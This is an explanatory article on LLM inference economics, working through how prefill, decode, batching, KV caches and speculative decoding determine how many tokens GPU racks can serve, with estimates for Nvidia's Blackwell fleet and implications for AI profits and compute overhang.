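# How many tokens a GPU fleet can serve, and what that implies for AI profits and the compute overhang

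## What a forward pass is, and why serving capacity matters

Serving capacity is how fast a set of computer chips can produce text with a trained AI model. A model does work only while chips run it, so this speed limits how much AI anyone can deploy, however capable the model is. Forecasters estimate serving capacity to judge whether AI companies can make money and how much work a new model could do soon after its release.

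A large language model takes in and produces text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. To produce a token, chips convert the text so far into numbers and multiply these through the matrices, layer by layer, to get a probability for every possible next token. One run of this calculation is called a forward pass. In ordinary generation, the software picks one token after each pass and adds it to the end of the text before running the next.

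Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion FLOP per token.

Many recent models need less arithmetic per token than their size suggests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called the active parameters. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, gives the example of DeepSeek V3 in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. This Chinese model has about 700 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It is about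 ten times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model above but needs about half as much arithmetic per token.

All of this describes inference, the running of a finished model. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's parameters. It also uses forward passes, over text that already exists, but after each one the chips run a backward pass to work out how every parameter should change. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research group Epoch AI. A company has to divide its chips between the two. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference, serving around one billion users, and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

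### What a GPU offers

Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which can do many multiplications at once. For inference, a GPU's memory matters at least as much as its arithmetic speed, which is the figure people usually quote. A GPU keeps the model's weights in memory chips beside its arithmetic units and has to move them to those units before multiplying by them. So memory size limits how much data a GPU can hold, and memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, limits how fast it can use that data.

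Nvidia sells its recent GPUs in racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists the specifications of one such rack, the GB200 NVL72. Dividing by 72 gives the approximate share of each GPU:

| | Whole rack | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (4-bit numbers) | 720,000 trillion FLOP/s | 10,000 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory size | 13.4 terabytes | 186 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes/s | 8 terabytes/s |

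The "4-bit" in the first row is the number format. Each parameter takes up half a byte in 4-bit format, compared with one byte in 8-bit, and lower-precision numbers are faster to move and multiply.

The rack can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. One byte holds two 4-bit parameters, and processing a single token takes only four operations on them. Unless the chips do more operations with each byte they fetch, nearly all of their arithmetic capacity goes unused.

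Large models do not fit on one chip, so the links between chips matter. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up 500 gigabytes even in 4-bit form. Engineers spread such a model over many GPUs, typically with different experts on different chips, so every token's intermediate results must travel between them. Inside an Nvidia rack, data can get from any GPU to any other in two hops through switches. Pope says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the connection out of the rack is about eight times slower, which is why engineers try to keep each layer of experts within a single rack.

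### One request, from prompt to answer

In *Inference Arithmetic*, Fergus Finn, an engineer at the inference company Doubleword, follows a single request through the hardware. The user sends a prompt of 1,024 tokens, around 770 words, and gets an answer of the same length. The model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, without experts, in 8-bit numbers. The hardware has an arithmetic speed of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second, which matches two of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

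The first stage is prefill. The whole prompt is known in advance, so the chips can process all 1,024 tokens in parallel, and each weight they fetch serves every one of those tokens. Arithmetic speed sets the pace:

(2 × 1,024 tokens × 69.35 billion parameters + 2.7 trillion FLOP for attention) ÷ 3,958 trillion FLOP/s = 36.6 milliseconds

Attention is the part of the calculation that combines each token with the tokens before it. It needs two sets of numbers from every earlier token, a "key" and a "value". These stay the same once the chips have computed them, so the software stores them in a "KV cache". At this request's average length, the cache takes up about 250 megabytes.

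The chips then write the answer, a phase called decode. They cannot generate the tokens in parallel, because each new token depends on the one before. For each token, they have to fetch all 69 gigabytes of weights and the request's KV cache. If this were the only request on the chips, the fetching would take 10.4 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic about 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

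Batching puts that idle time to use. The server handles many requests together, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. Finn assumes a batch size of 64. Only the KV caches multiply, since each request has its own, and together they come to 16.1 gigabytes:

(69.3 gigabytes of weights + 16.1 gigabytes of KV cache) ÷ 6.7 terabytes/s = 12.75 milliseconds per step

The user now waits 13.1 seconds for the full answer, compared with 10.7 seconds for a user alone on the chips, while the throughput of the two chips, with prefill included, rises from about 96 output tokens per second to 4,255. These throughput figures are theoretical maximums. Finn reports that real systems reach 20 to 50 percent of them because of software overhead and imperfect communication between chips.

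Batching works even when users send their requests at different moments. Pope compares the server to a railway with a train leaving every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one train waits at most 20 milliseconds for the next, and the trip takes another 20. Without batching, he says, serving a model can cost a thousand times as much per token.

Larger batches slow the output for each user, because each step takes longer as the caches add up. They also eventually fill the memory. With the weights loaded, Finn's two chips would have about 90 gigabytes left, enough for about 360 requests of the length he assumes. A request with 100,000 tokens of context (everything in the prompt and the answer so far) needs about 16 gigabytes of cache, so only five would fit.

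### The question and its uses

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, asked how many forward passes of a language model a given set of GPUs can do. He wanted to know because the answer bears on how profitable AI will be in the short term, how powerful AI systems could soon become, and how large the "compute overhang" is, meaning the computing capacity already available when a new capability arrives. Todd said he was not a specialist and could not find an accessible explanation. He had often seen people divide a chip's advertised FLOP/s by the FLOP in a forward pass, but he thought the result was much too high. His own figure for GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100 chip was about a tenth of it.

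Todd counts one forward pass per token per request. One step of Finn's batch is therefore 64 forward passes, and the number of forward passes during decode equals the number of output tokens.

Profitability depends on the cost per token, which is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. Pope uses a rental price of around $2 an hour for a GPU. At that price, Finn's pair costs $4 an hour and can produce at most 15.3 million output tokens in that hour, so a million tokens cost at least 26 cents. At 20 to 50 percent of that maximum output, they cost between 52 cents and $1.31. Serving the same users one at a time would cost more than $11 per million tokens, even if the GPUs ran at their maximum speed. A company's gross margin on serving is the difference between its price and its cost per token, as a share of the price. This margin excludes the cost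 of chips used for research and training, which for OpenAI is about as much as the cost of serving, according to Epoch AI's figures.

How powerful AI could soon become depends partly on how many copies of a model can work at once. Dividing a fleet's daily token output by the number of tokens one worker needs in a day gives an estimate of that number. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 handled about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would correspond to about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needed many more tokens than that to do a day's worth of human work. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI arrives at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The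 estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do. The daily token count is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's estimate based on OpenAI's hardware alone ranges from 10 to 100 trillion.

The overhang argument compares the same daily output with the number of tokens that a first use of the new capability would need. Suppose that use were to run as many AI workers as the leading AI companies have staff, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000. If each AI worker needed 8 million tokens a day, the top of the range that Epoch AI derives from software tasks, together they would need 80 billion. A fleet that can produce 19 trillion tokens a day could supply that more than two hundred times over. This assumes that a token from the new model takes no more compute to produce than one from GPT-5. It also assumes that chips busy serving paying customers would be available, which is much more contentious.

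### What has to be fixed first

None of these divisions means anything until someone has fixed the model, the context length and the speed per user. The model sets the arithmetic per token and the weight of what the chips must fetch. The effect of context length shows in Epoch AI's estimate for all of the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs. Epoch AI had them serve Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens per second per user, with answers of 1,000 tokens throughout, and changed only the length of the prompt:

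| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Every row uses the same chips and model, but the results differ by a factor of 40. The longest prompts most closely resemble heavy use by AI agents, whose prompts include long histories of files and earlier steps.

Speed per user is more a matter of choice. A few years ago 10 tokens per second was enough, because people read at about that speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calls this benchmark obsolete now that models reason at length and work in long automated loops. The estimate above uses 35 tokens per second, roughly what users of several leading models were getting in spring 2026. Some companies also sell a fast mode that, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, costs six times as much for two and a half times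 the speed. Higher speed means smaller batches, so a fleet produces fewer tokens in total when it serves everyone faster.

A throughput figure also depends on which tokens it includes. Google said in 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Epoch AI thinks this very likely covers input as well as output. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, Google would be generating around 130 million output tokens per second.

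## How to estimate the number of tokens a fixed set of chips can serve

Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit how many tokens chips serve from a language model, but the simplest estimates of serving capacity include only one of the two. Better estimates are based on how much of each a typical request uses, and are then adjusted to fit measured speeds.

### Todd's two bounds

Todd's 2024 post shows how far apart the simple estimates can be. He took GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to have 280 billion active parameters in 16-bit format, which means two bytes each. One token then needs 560 billion FLOP, and the chips have to fetch 560 gigabytes of weights. Nvidia lists its A100 chip at 312 trillion FLOP/s, with a bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second:

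312 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 560 billion FLOP = about 560 tokens per second

2,000 gigabytes/s ÷ 560 gigabytes = about 4 tokens per second

Todd treated the first figure as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. To find out where real systems lie between them, he used an estimate from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that 128 A100s could produce a million GPT-4 tokens for $4.90 of computing, with contexts of 8,000 tokens. If an A100 rents for $1 an hour, the cluster costs $128 an hour and has to produce about 26 million tokens an hour, or nearly 60 per chip per second. If the rent were $1.50 an hour, each chip would have to produce 85 tokens per second.

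The lower bound is so low because it assumes a batch size of one. With ten users in the batch, the memory limit rises from about 4 tokens per second to about 36. It keeps rising with batch size until the arithmetic takes longer than fetching data from memory.

Ege Erdil worked out where that happens in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, his 2025 paper for Epoch AI. In the simplest version of his model, for a single chip and short prompts, each step takes the longer of two times:

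fetching time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

The two are equal when

batch size = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

The number of parameters cancels out, so this critical batch size depends only on the chip and the number format. Increasing the batch up to this size makes each token cheaper without slowing anyone's answer, but increasing it further only slows the answers. For an A100 with 16-bit numbers the critical size is 156, which is also the ratio between Todd's two bounds. The gap between them therefore reflects whether the chip serves one user or 156 at once, rather than uncertainty about the chip. On this idealised chip, a batch of 16 would be enough to match the SemiAnalysis figure.

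GPT-4's real batches must have been larger, because it is a mixture-of-experts model with about eight times as many parameters as Todd counted. He set this complication aside. In a batch, different tokens use different experts, and the chips end up fetching nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in *s*, chosen at random, a batch of *b* tokens calls on a share of the experts equal to

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

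If one expert in 31 is active for each token, a batch of ten requests uses about 28 percent of the experts and a batch of a hundred uses about 96 percent. Each expert processes only a few of the tokens in the batch, so a sparse model needs a much bigger batch than a dense one to make good use of each fetch of the weights from memory.

Benchmark results that MLCommons published in November 2026 show the effect of batching on real hardware. With five requests at a time, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin rack produced 804 output tokens per second, or 161 per user, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). With 1,536 at a time, it produced 48,929, or 32 per user. Total output rose sixtyfold, while each user's speed fell to a fifth. The slowest tenth of users waited at least 9.2 seconds for the first token, compared with 0.2 seconds in the small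 batch.

### Input and output tokens run at different speeds

Todd counted input and output tokens alike, treating a request with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens as 1,050 forward passes. This is about right for the amount of arithmetic, but a commenter on his post objected that chips process input tokens much faster than output tokens. The commenter had measured about 100,000 input tokens per second and perhaps 3,200 output tokens per second on eight H100s running Llama 3 70B, with long prompts and standard software.

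The commenter thought the input speed was close to the hardware's limit, which they calculated as 114,000 tokens per second by dividing the speed of eight chips, at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s each, by 70 billion FLOP per token. But this counts one FLOP per parameter instead of two. The limit with 16-bit numbers is only 57,000, well below the measured speed. The measurement makes more sense if the model ran in 8-bit format, which doubles an H100's arithmetic speed and brings the limit back to 114,000. Even then, the chips would have been working at 88 percent of their peak, while Erdil assumes that an H100 can sustain 70 percent at most. Some of the prompts may have shared text that the software had already processed, which would raise the measured speed.

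The output figure, by contrast, may be too low, because the commenter had not tuned the system and expected it could do better. A thirtyfold difference is therefore probably too large for a well-run service. The commenter guessed that chips reach 50 to 75 percent of peak arithmetic speed on input tokens and about 15 percent on output tokens, a difference of three to five times.

Erdil gets the same range from his model. He puts utilisation at about 17 percent when H100s generate output with Llama 3 70B at a commercially sensible speed, and expects 50 percent or more when they process input. He points out that this difference fits OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o, which were about three times as high for output as for input.

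This gives a rough rule for short prompts: the number of input tokens is about half the arithmetic bound, and the number of output tokens is a third to a fifth of that. For Todd's bound of 560, the rule gives 280 input tokens or 56 to 93 output tokens per second for each A100. His figure of 60 was therefore a reasonable estimate for output but much too low for input.

### A worked estimate for one rack

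In May 2026 Epoch AI published a fuller estimate that covers both stages of a request. It is for Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, running on a current machine, the GB200 NVL72 rack. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the batch size is *B*.

For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move the data, and counts only the longer of the two. This works because one is often so much longer that the other hardly matters. When the two times are similar, the chips can do both at once, loading the weights for the model's next layer while they compute the current one.

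The arithmetic for each token has two parts:

FLOP for weights = 2 × active parameters

FLOP for attention = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

Each layer runs many parallel copies of the attention calculation, called heads. For every earlier token, a head uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's numbers with each key to calculate how relevant that earlier token is, then adds up the values in proportion to their tokens' relevance. Each number in the keys and values requires one multiplication and one addition. The work per token therefore grows with the length of the context, and the work for a whole prompt grows with the square of its length.

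During prefill the weights dominate. The rack runs them in 4-bit format, at 720,000 trillion FLOP/s:

8,000 tokens × 2 × 32 billion ÷ 720,000 trillion FLOP/s = 0.7 milliseconds per request

Attention runs more slowly, in 8-bit format, and brings the total to about 1 millisecond. Moving the data takes much less time. The chips fetch the 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. They also write each request's KV cache to memory:

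cache size = numbers stored per token and layer × layers × bytes per number × context length

For Kimi this is 280 megabytes per request, and writing it takes half a microsecond.

During decode, fetching the weights for all 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the batch. For each request, reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer, and the arithmetic takes only 0.3 milliseconds.

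| | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B ms | 868 + 0.5 × B ms |

In the decode row, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic at every batch size. Erdil's calculation for a simple chip left out the caches, so a large enough batch made arithmetic the limit. Each additional user adds another cache to read, and for Kimi with prompts of this length, reading it takes longer than doing the user's arithmetic.

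The caches would be a bigger problem if Kimi used ordinary attention. Instead, it uses multi-head latent attention, as the Chinese company DeepSeek also does, which reduces its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token. The 70-billion-parameter Llama in Finn's example, a far smaller model, needs about 160. With this technique, the software stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, in place of separate keys and values for the heads. Each head then has to work with the compressed list, which is longer than its own keys and values would be (512 numbers instead of 128, in Epoch AI's example), so attention during decode takes three to four times as much arithmetic. The smaller cache is worth the extra arithmetic because the arithmetic units are underused during decode.

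### Overlapping the two stages

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and hardly uses the memory bandwidth, while decode does the reverse. A technique called chunked prefill exploits this. The software cuts new prompts into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode step, so that a fetch of the weights serves both the users who are waiting for their next token and the prompts of the users who come after them. The total time for a batch is then the longer of all the arithmetic and all the data movement:

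arithmetic: (1 + 0.5) × B ms

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B ms

These are equal at a batch size of 869. With that many users, the two stages would take about 2.2 seconds if they ran one after the other, but they take 1.3 seconds when they overlap. The rack then produces about 667,000 output tokens per second. Larger batches don't raise this, because arithmetic has become the limit.

The arithmetic line uses 0.5, Epoch AI's figure for decode. Epoch AI had derived 0.3, the number in the table, and does not explain the difference. With 0.3, the crossover would come at about 1,090 users and the maximum would be 770,000 tokens per second, so the choice changes the results by about 15 percent.

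The overlap is also less complete than the formula implies. Prompt tokens and output tokens can share a fetch of the weights, but each request's attention needs its own cache and has to run separately. Epoch AI accounts for this in its final figures. The effect is small at 8,000 tokens but larger for long prompts. Not everyone uses chunked prefill, either. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Nvidia's most competitive rack setups for a large DeepSeek model run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips.

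### Getting several tokens from one pass

Each output token depends on the ones before it, so a model normally needs one forward pass per token. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens for each pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all of them in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The software goes through the draft in order. It keeps a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from a corrected set of probabilities. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text the large model would produce by itself.

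If each drafted token has a probability *a* of passing, and the draft has *g* tokens, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

In his tests on Llama models, between 70 and 90 percent of drafted tokens were accepted. At an 80 percent acceptance rate, a draft of four tokens yields just under three output tokens per forward pass. Generating text therefore takes fewer forward passes than there are output tokens, whereas Todd counted one pass per token.

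Epoch AI also finds that speculative decoding triples the speed of decode at a given batch size. Total throughput rises less, by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster. The technique helps only while bandwidth rather than arithmetic is the limit, because the large model has to do the arithmetic for every drafted token, including those the software throws away. For the rack above, speculative decoding therefore mostly lets a smaller batch reach the same maximum throughput, which gives each user faster output.

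### Fitting the estimate to measurements

The estimate so far assumes that every component in the rack runs at its advertised speed and that chips exchange data instantly. Under those assumptions, each user at the crossover would get 1,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or over 750 tokens per second. In Epoch AI's spot checks in spring 2026, leading models produced between 30 and 60 tokens per second.

To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on various Nvidia GPUs. The runs come from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. For each run, Epoch AI predicted how long users would wait for the first token and for each token after it. It then adjusted three numbers until the predictions came as close as possible to the measurements:

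| Adjustment | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips reach | 65% |
| Share of peak memory bandwidth that they reach | 30% |
| Fixed delay per token | 5 milliseconds |

These adjustments lower the rack's estimated throughput by a little over a third, to about 400,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI gives the unadjusted figure as 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another.

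Most of that comes from the first adjustment, because arithmetic is the limit at large batch sizes, and 65 percent of the simple formula's 667,000 would be 433,000. The low bandwidth figure mainly raises the crossover, which moves from about 870 users to about 4,500, before speculative decoding, when both percentages are put into the same formula. The fixed delay also favours large batches, since it is the same however many users share it. If every user got 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI allows, a rack producing 400,000 would serve about 11,400 requests at once. Their caches would take up about 3.4 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes, so they would fit easily.

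The estimate of 400,000 may be too high for two reasons. First, it extrapolates from smaller systems. Before adjustment, the model overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average. The final correction is much smaller because the error was smaller in runs with high throughput, but the largest Kimi runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. Second, 400,000 is 62 percent of the theoretical maximum, while Finn reports 20 to 50 percent for Llama 70B on an earlier version of the same benchmark. At 50 percent, the rack would produce about 320,000.

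Epoch AI's estimate is weaker for long prompts. The fixed-length tests in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* use prompts of 1,000 or 8,000 tokens, and SemiAnalysis added its long coding sessions only in August 2026, three months after the estimate. Any figure for prompts of 25,000 or 128,000 tokens almost certainly relies on adjustments that Epoch AI fitted to much shorter prompts.

### Why faster answers cost so much throughput

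Erdil's full model from 2025 and Epoch AI's 2026 Kimi estimate are both based on the longer of arithmetic time and data time. Epoch AI's estimate finds the highest throughput at a set minimum speed per user, while Erdil's model calculates how much throughput an operator has to give up for each increase in speed. That calculation requires modeling communication between chips in detail, which Epoch AI's estimate includes in its three adjustments instead.

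An operator can speed up each step by spreading the model over more GPUs, so that each has fewer weights to fetch. But the GPUs then have to combine their partial results, about four times in every layer. On H100s each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, even if there is almost nothing to send, and starting each calculation takes another 4. In a Llama model with 80 layers this adds up:

80 layers × 4 exchanges × 10.8 microseconds = 3.5 milliseconds per token

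That is close to the 5 milliseconds that Epoch AI later fitted to the Kimi runs. Erdil also assumes that chips reach 70 percent of their peak arithmetic speed, close to the 65 percent in Epoch AI's fit. For bandwidth, Erdil assumes 75 percent of the peak, while the fit gives 30 percent, partly because the fitted figure also includes the time data spends travelling between GPUs.

GPUs take longer to exchange data as more of them share the work, so beyond a certain number, adding GPUs makes the model slower. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 H100s, which would give a single user 189 tokens per second with speculative decoding. GPT-4 would run fastest on 460 H100s, at 106 tokens per second. As a rule of thumb, the top speed of a model without experts falls with the square root of its size. With short prompts, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about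 20 percent.

One of Erdil's examples shows how much generating output faster for each user can reduce total throughput. For DeepSeek V3, a model much like Kimi with 37 billion active parameters, he finds that a sensible setup for fast output uses 54 H100s to serve 247 requests at 116 tokens per second each. That is about 530 output tokens per second per GPU. Epoch AI's adjusted figure for Kimi is about 5,600 per GPU, about ten times as many, even though it accounts for processing 8,000-token prompts.

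Newer chips explain some of this. Each GPU in the GB200 rack has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 and about five times the arithmetic speed, comparing the GB200's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. Much of the rest comes from the speed per user. At 116 tokens per second per user, Erdil's H100s use about 2 percent of their peak arithmetic speed on DeepSeek's weights. A slower service could have processed many more requests in each step.

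### All the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025

By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold enough Blackwell-generation GPUs by the end of 2025 to fill about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. A GB300 rack has the same bandwidth as a GB200 rack, but 50% more memory and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic. At 400,000 tokens per second each, the GB200 racks would produce about 11 billion output tokens per second. Adding the GB300 racks brings the total to roughly 20 billion.

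That total assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6 around the clock, with none set aside for training or research. But it leaves out other kinds of chip, which make up about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. It is also a year old, and Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents has been growing much faster than arithmetic speed alone.

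The totals for longer prompts are far lower. Counting input tokens as well shows why:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Each request has 1,000 output tokens, so the last column is nine times the output in the first row and 129 times the output in the third. Output falls by a factor of 40 from top to bottom, but the total number of tokens the chips process falls by a factor of less than three. So most of the fortyfold spread comes from the chips processing more input for each output token.

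The remaining factor of three comes mainly from attention. When a prompt becomes 16 times as long, the arithmetic for the weights also grows 16 times, from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds per request, but attention over the prompt grows about 256 times. Attention is a minor part of prefill at 8,000 tokens but most of it at 128,000. For the same reason, arithmetic becomes the limit at much smaller batch sizes when prompts are longer. In the unadjusted model, that crossover falls from 869 users to 130 when the prompt grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens.

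Long prompts can affect other models differently. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and a more conventional form of attention. Its cache takes up 360 kilobytes per token, so at a context of 100,000 tokens the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache per request at every step. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven requests in the batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Memory bandwidth is then the limit during decode, and a larger batch doesn't help because the caches grow along with it. DeepSeek V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token in Erdil's calculation, and he finds that attention arithmetic can become its limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. As prompts get longer, a world total for a model like Mistral's would therefore fall because of memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic, and new chips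 with more bandwidth would raise it more than they would for a model like DeepSeek V3.

The figure for the longest prompts is probably too low for the use it is meant to represent. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens. An AI agent working on a programming task sends dozens or hundreds of requests in a row, and each repeats nearly everything in the one before. If the earlier caches are still in memory, the chips process only the new tokens. In coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and in one test the GPUs' own memory already held 91 percent of the input.

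If the chips could reuse the whole prompt every time, they could skip prefill, but they would still have to read each request's cache, about 4.5 gigabytes at this length, for every step of the answer. By a rough calculation with the fitted bandwidth of 30 percent, a rack could then produce at most about 38,000 output tokens per second, and all 48,000 racks about 1.8 billion. That is between three and four times Epoch AI's 500 million, and speculative decoding would raise it further, since the chips can then read the cache once for several tokens. Real agents would get less, because part of each prompt is new and caches kept in memory between requests take up room that other users need.

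## Why chip counts and peak FLOP/s misstate serving capacity

Reports on the AI industry usually describe a fleet by its number of chips or its total arithmetic speed. To compare different kinds of chip, analysts convert that speed into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by that of an Nvidia H100. But fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can serve very different numbers of tokens, and the number of tasks they finish can differ greatly even when they serve the same number of tokens.

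Chip counts and total arithmetic speed can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined arithmetic speed doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

Arithmetic speed can also rise without producing more tokens. A GB300 rack does arithmetic 50 percent faster than a GB200 rack, but it would answer a single user hardly any faster because the two have the same memory bandwidth.

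Serving capacity can also rise without more GPUs. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran a large DeepSeek model on one server with eight B300 GPUs and 512 coding sessions open at once. When the server kept KV caches only in GPU memory, it ran out of room, and 60 percent of its prefill work went into text it had already processed. With shared flash storage for the older caches, the same GPUs produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour, and the share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds rose from 44 to 97 percent. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it has an interest in the result, but it is plausible that GPUs produce more output when they don't have to reprocess the same text.

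Better software can have a similar effect. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (doubleAI, 2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on the same B200 chips.

### What the Inference Performance Index adds

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes replacing FLOP/s with his Inference Performance Index when measuring how much AI a chip can serve. The index, which Epoch AI released in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as compute. It estimates each chip's capacity on a fixed set of agentic workloads, in GB300-equivalents.

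Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 by this measure. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, so comparing FLOP/s alone understates its advantage by a factor of about ten.

A GB300 has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 3.6 times the memory, and none of its main specifications is close to 25 times better. Much of the advantage comes from how memory and the links between chips work together, as a rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 gigabytes for KV caches, or 17.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip after loading the same weights. A request with 128,000 tokens of context needs 4.5 gigabytes of KV cache, so an H100 has room for about four such requests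 and a GB300 for about 62.

An operator could spread the model over several H100 servers to free up memory, but data would then have to cross the slow connections between them. Fast links across a larger group of chips are valuable even when the chips are the same. The index gives a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon in a server of eight. At every step, each GPU has to fetch its share of Kimi's weights, which takes nearly 8 milliseconds at full bandwidth when eight GPUs split them and less than one when 72 do.

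The factor of 25 comes from a model of chip behavior, but benchmarks on real hardware show differences of a similar size. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that the GB300 performed about 20 times better than the H100's generation on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 running Qwen3.5 delivered 12 times as much output per dollar as an H100. The difference per chip would be larger, since a B300 costs more.

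Some of the measured gap probably reflects less software tuning for older chips. Quilici and colleagues say that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers have focused on tuning the H100's generation for Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The ranking of systems also depends on the model. With MiniMax M3, servers of eight B200s or B300s had higher throughput per dollar than Nvidia's racks, partly because nobody had tuned the software to spread that model over a whole rack. An operator who relied on the index's factor of 1.9 to choose a system for MiniMax M3 would have got less throughput per dollar.

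### How fast serving capacity is growing

Since chips differ so much, growth in serving capacity depends on which chips companies buy as well as how many. Epoch AI has published several growth rates, and they measure different things:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Arithmetic speed of all AI chips | 3.3 times | Since 2022 |
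| 8-bit arithmetic speed of all AI chips | 2.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
| Agentic serving capacity of all AI chips | 4.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
| Serving capacity for a model like Kimi K2.6 | 3.4 times | Projection from May 2026 |

The first rate, 2.5 times a year for sales, comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's long-run rate for total capacity is higher, at 3.3 times a year, and covers a period that includes a surge in sales in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent sales will make up most of it. In the latest year the total grew by a factor of 2.6, which is already close to that rate.

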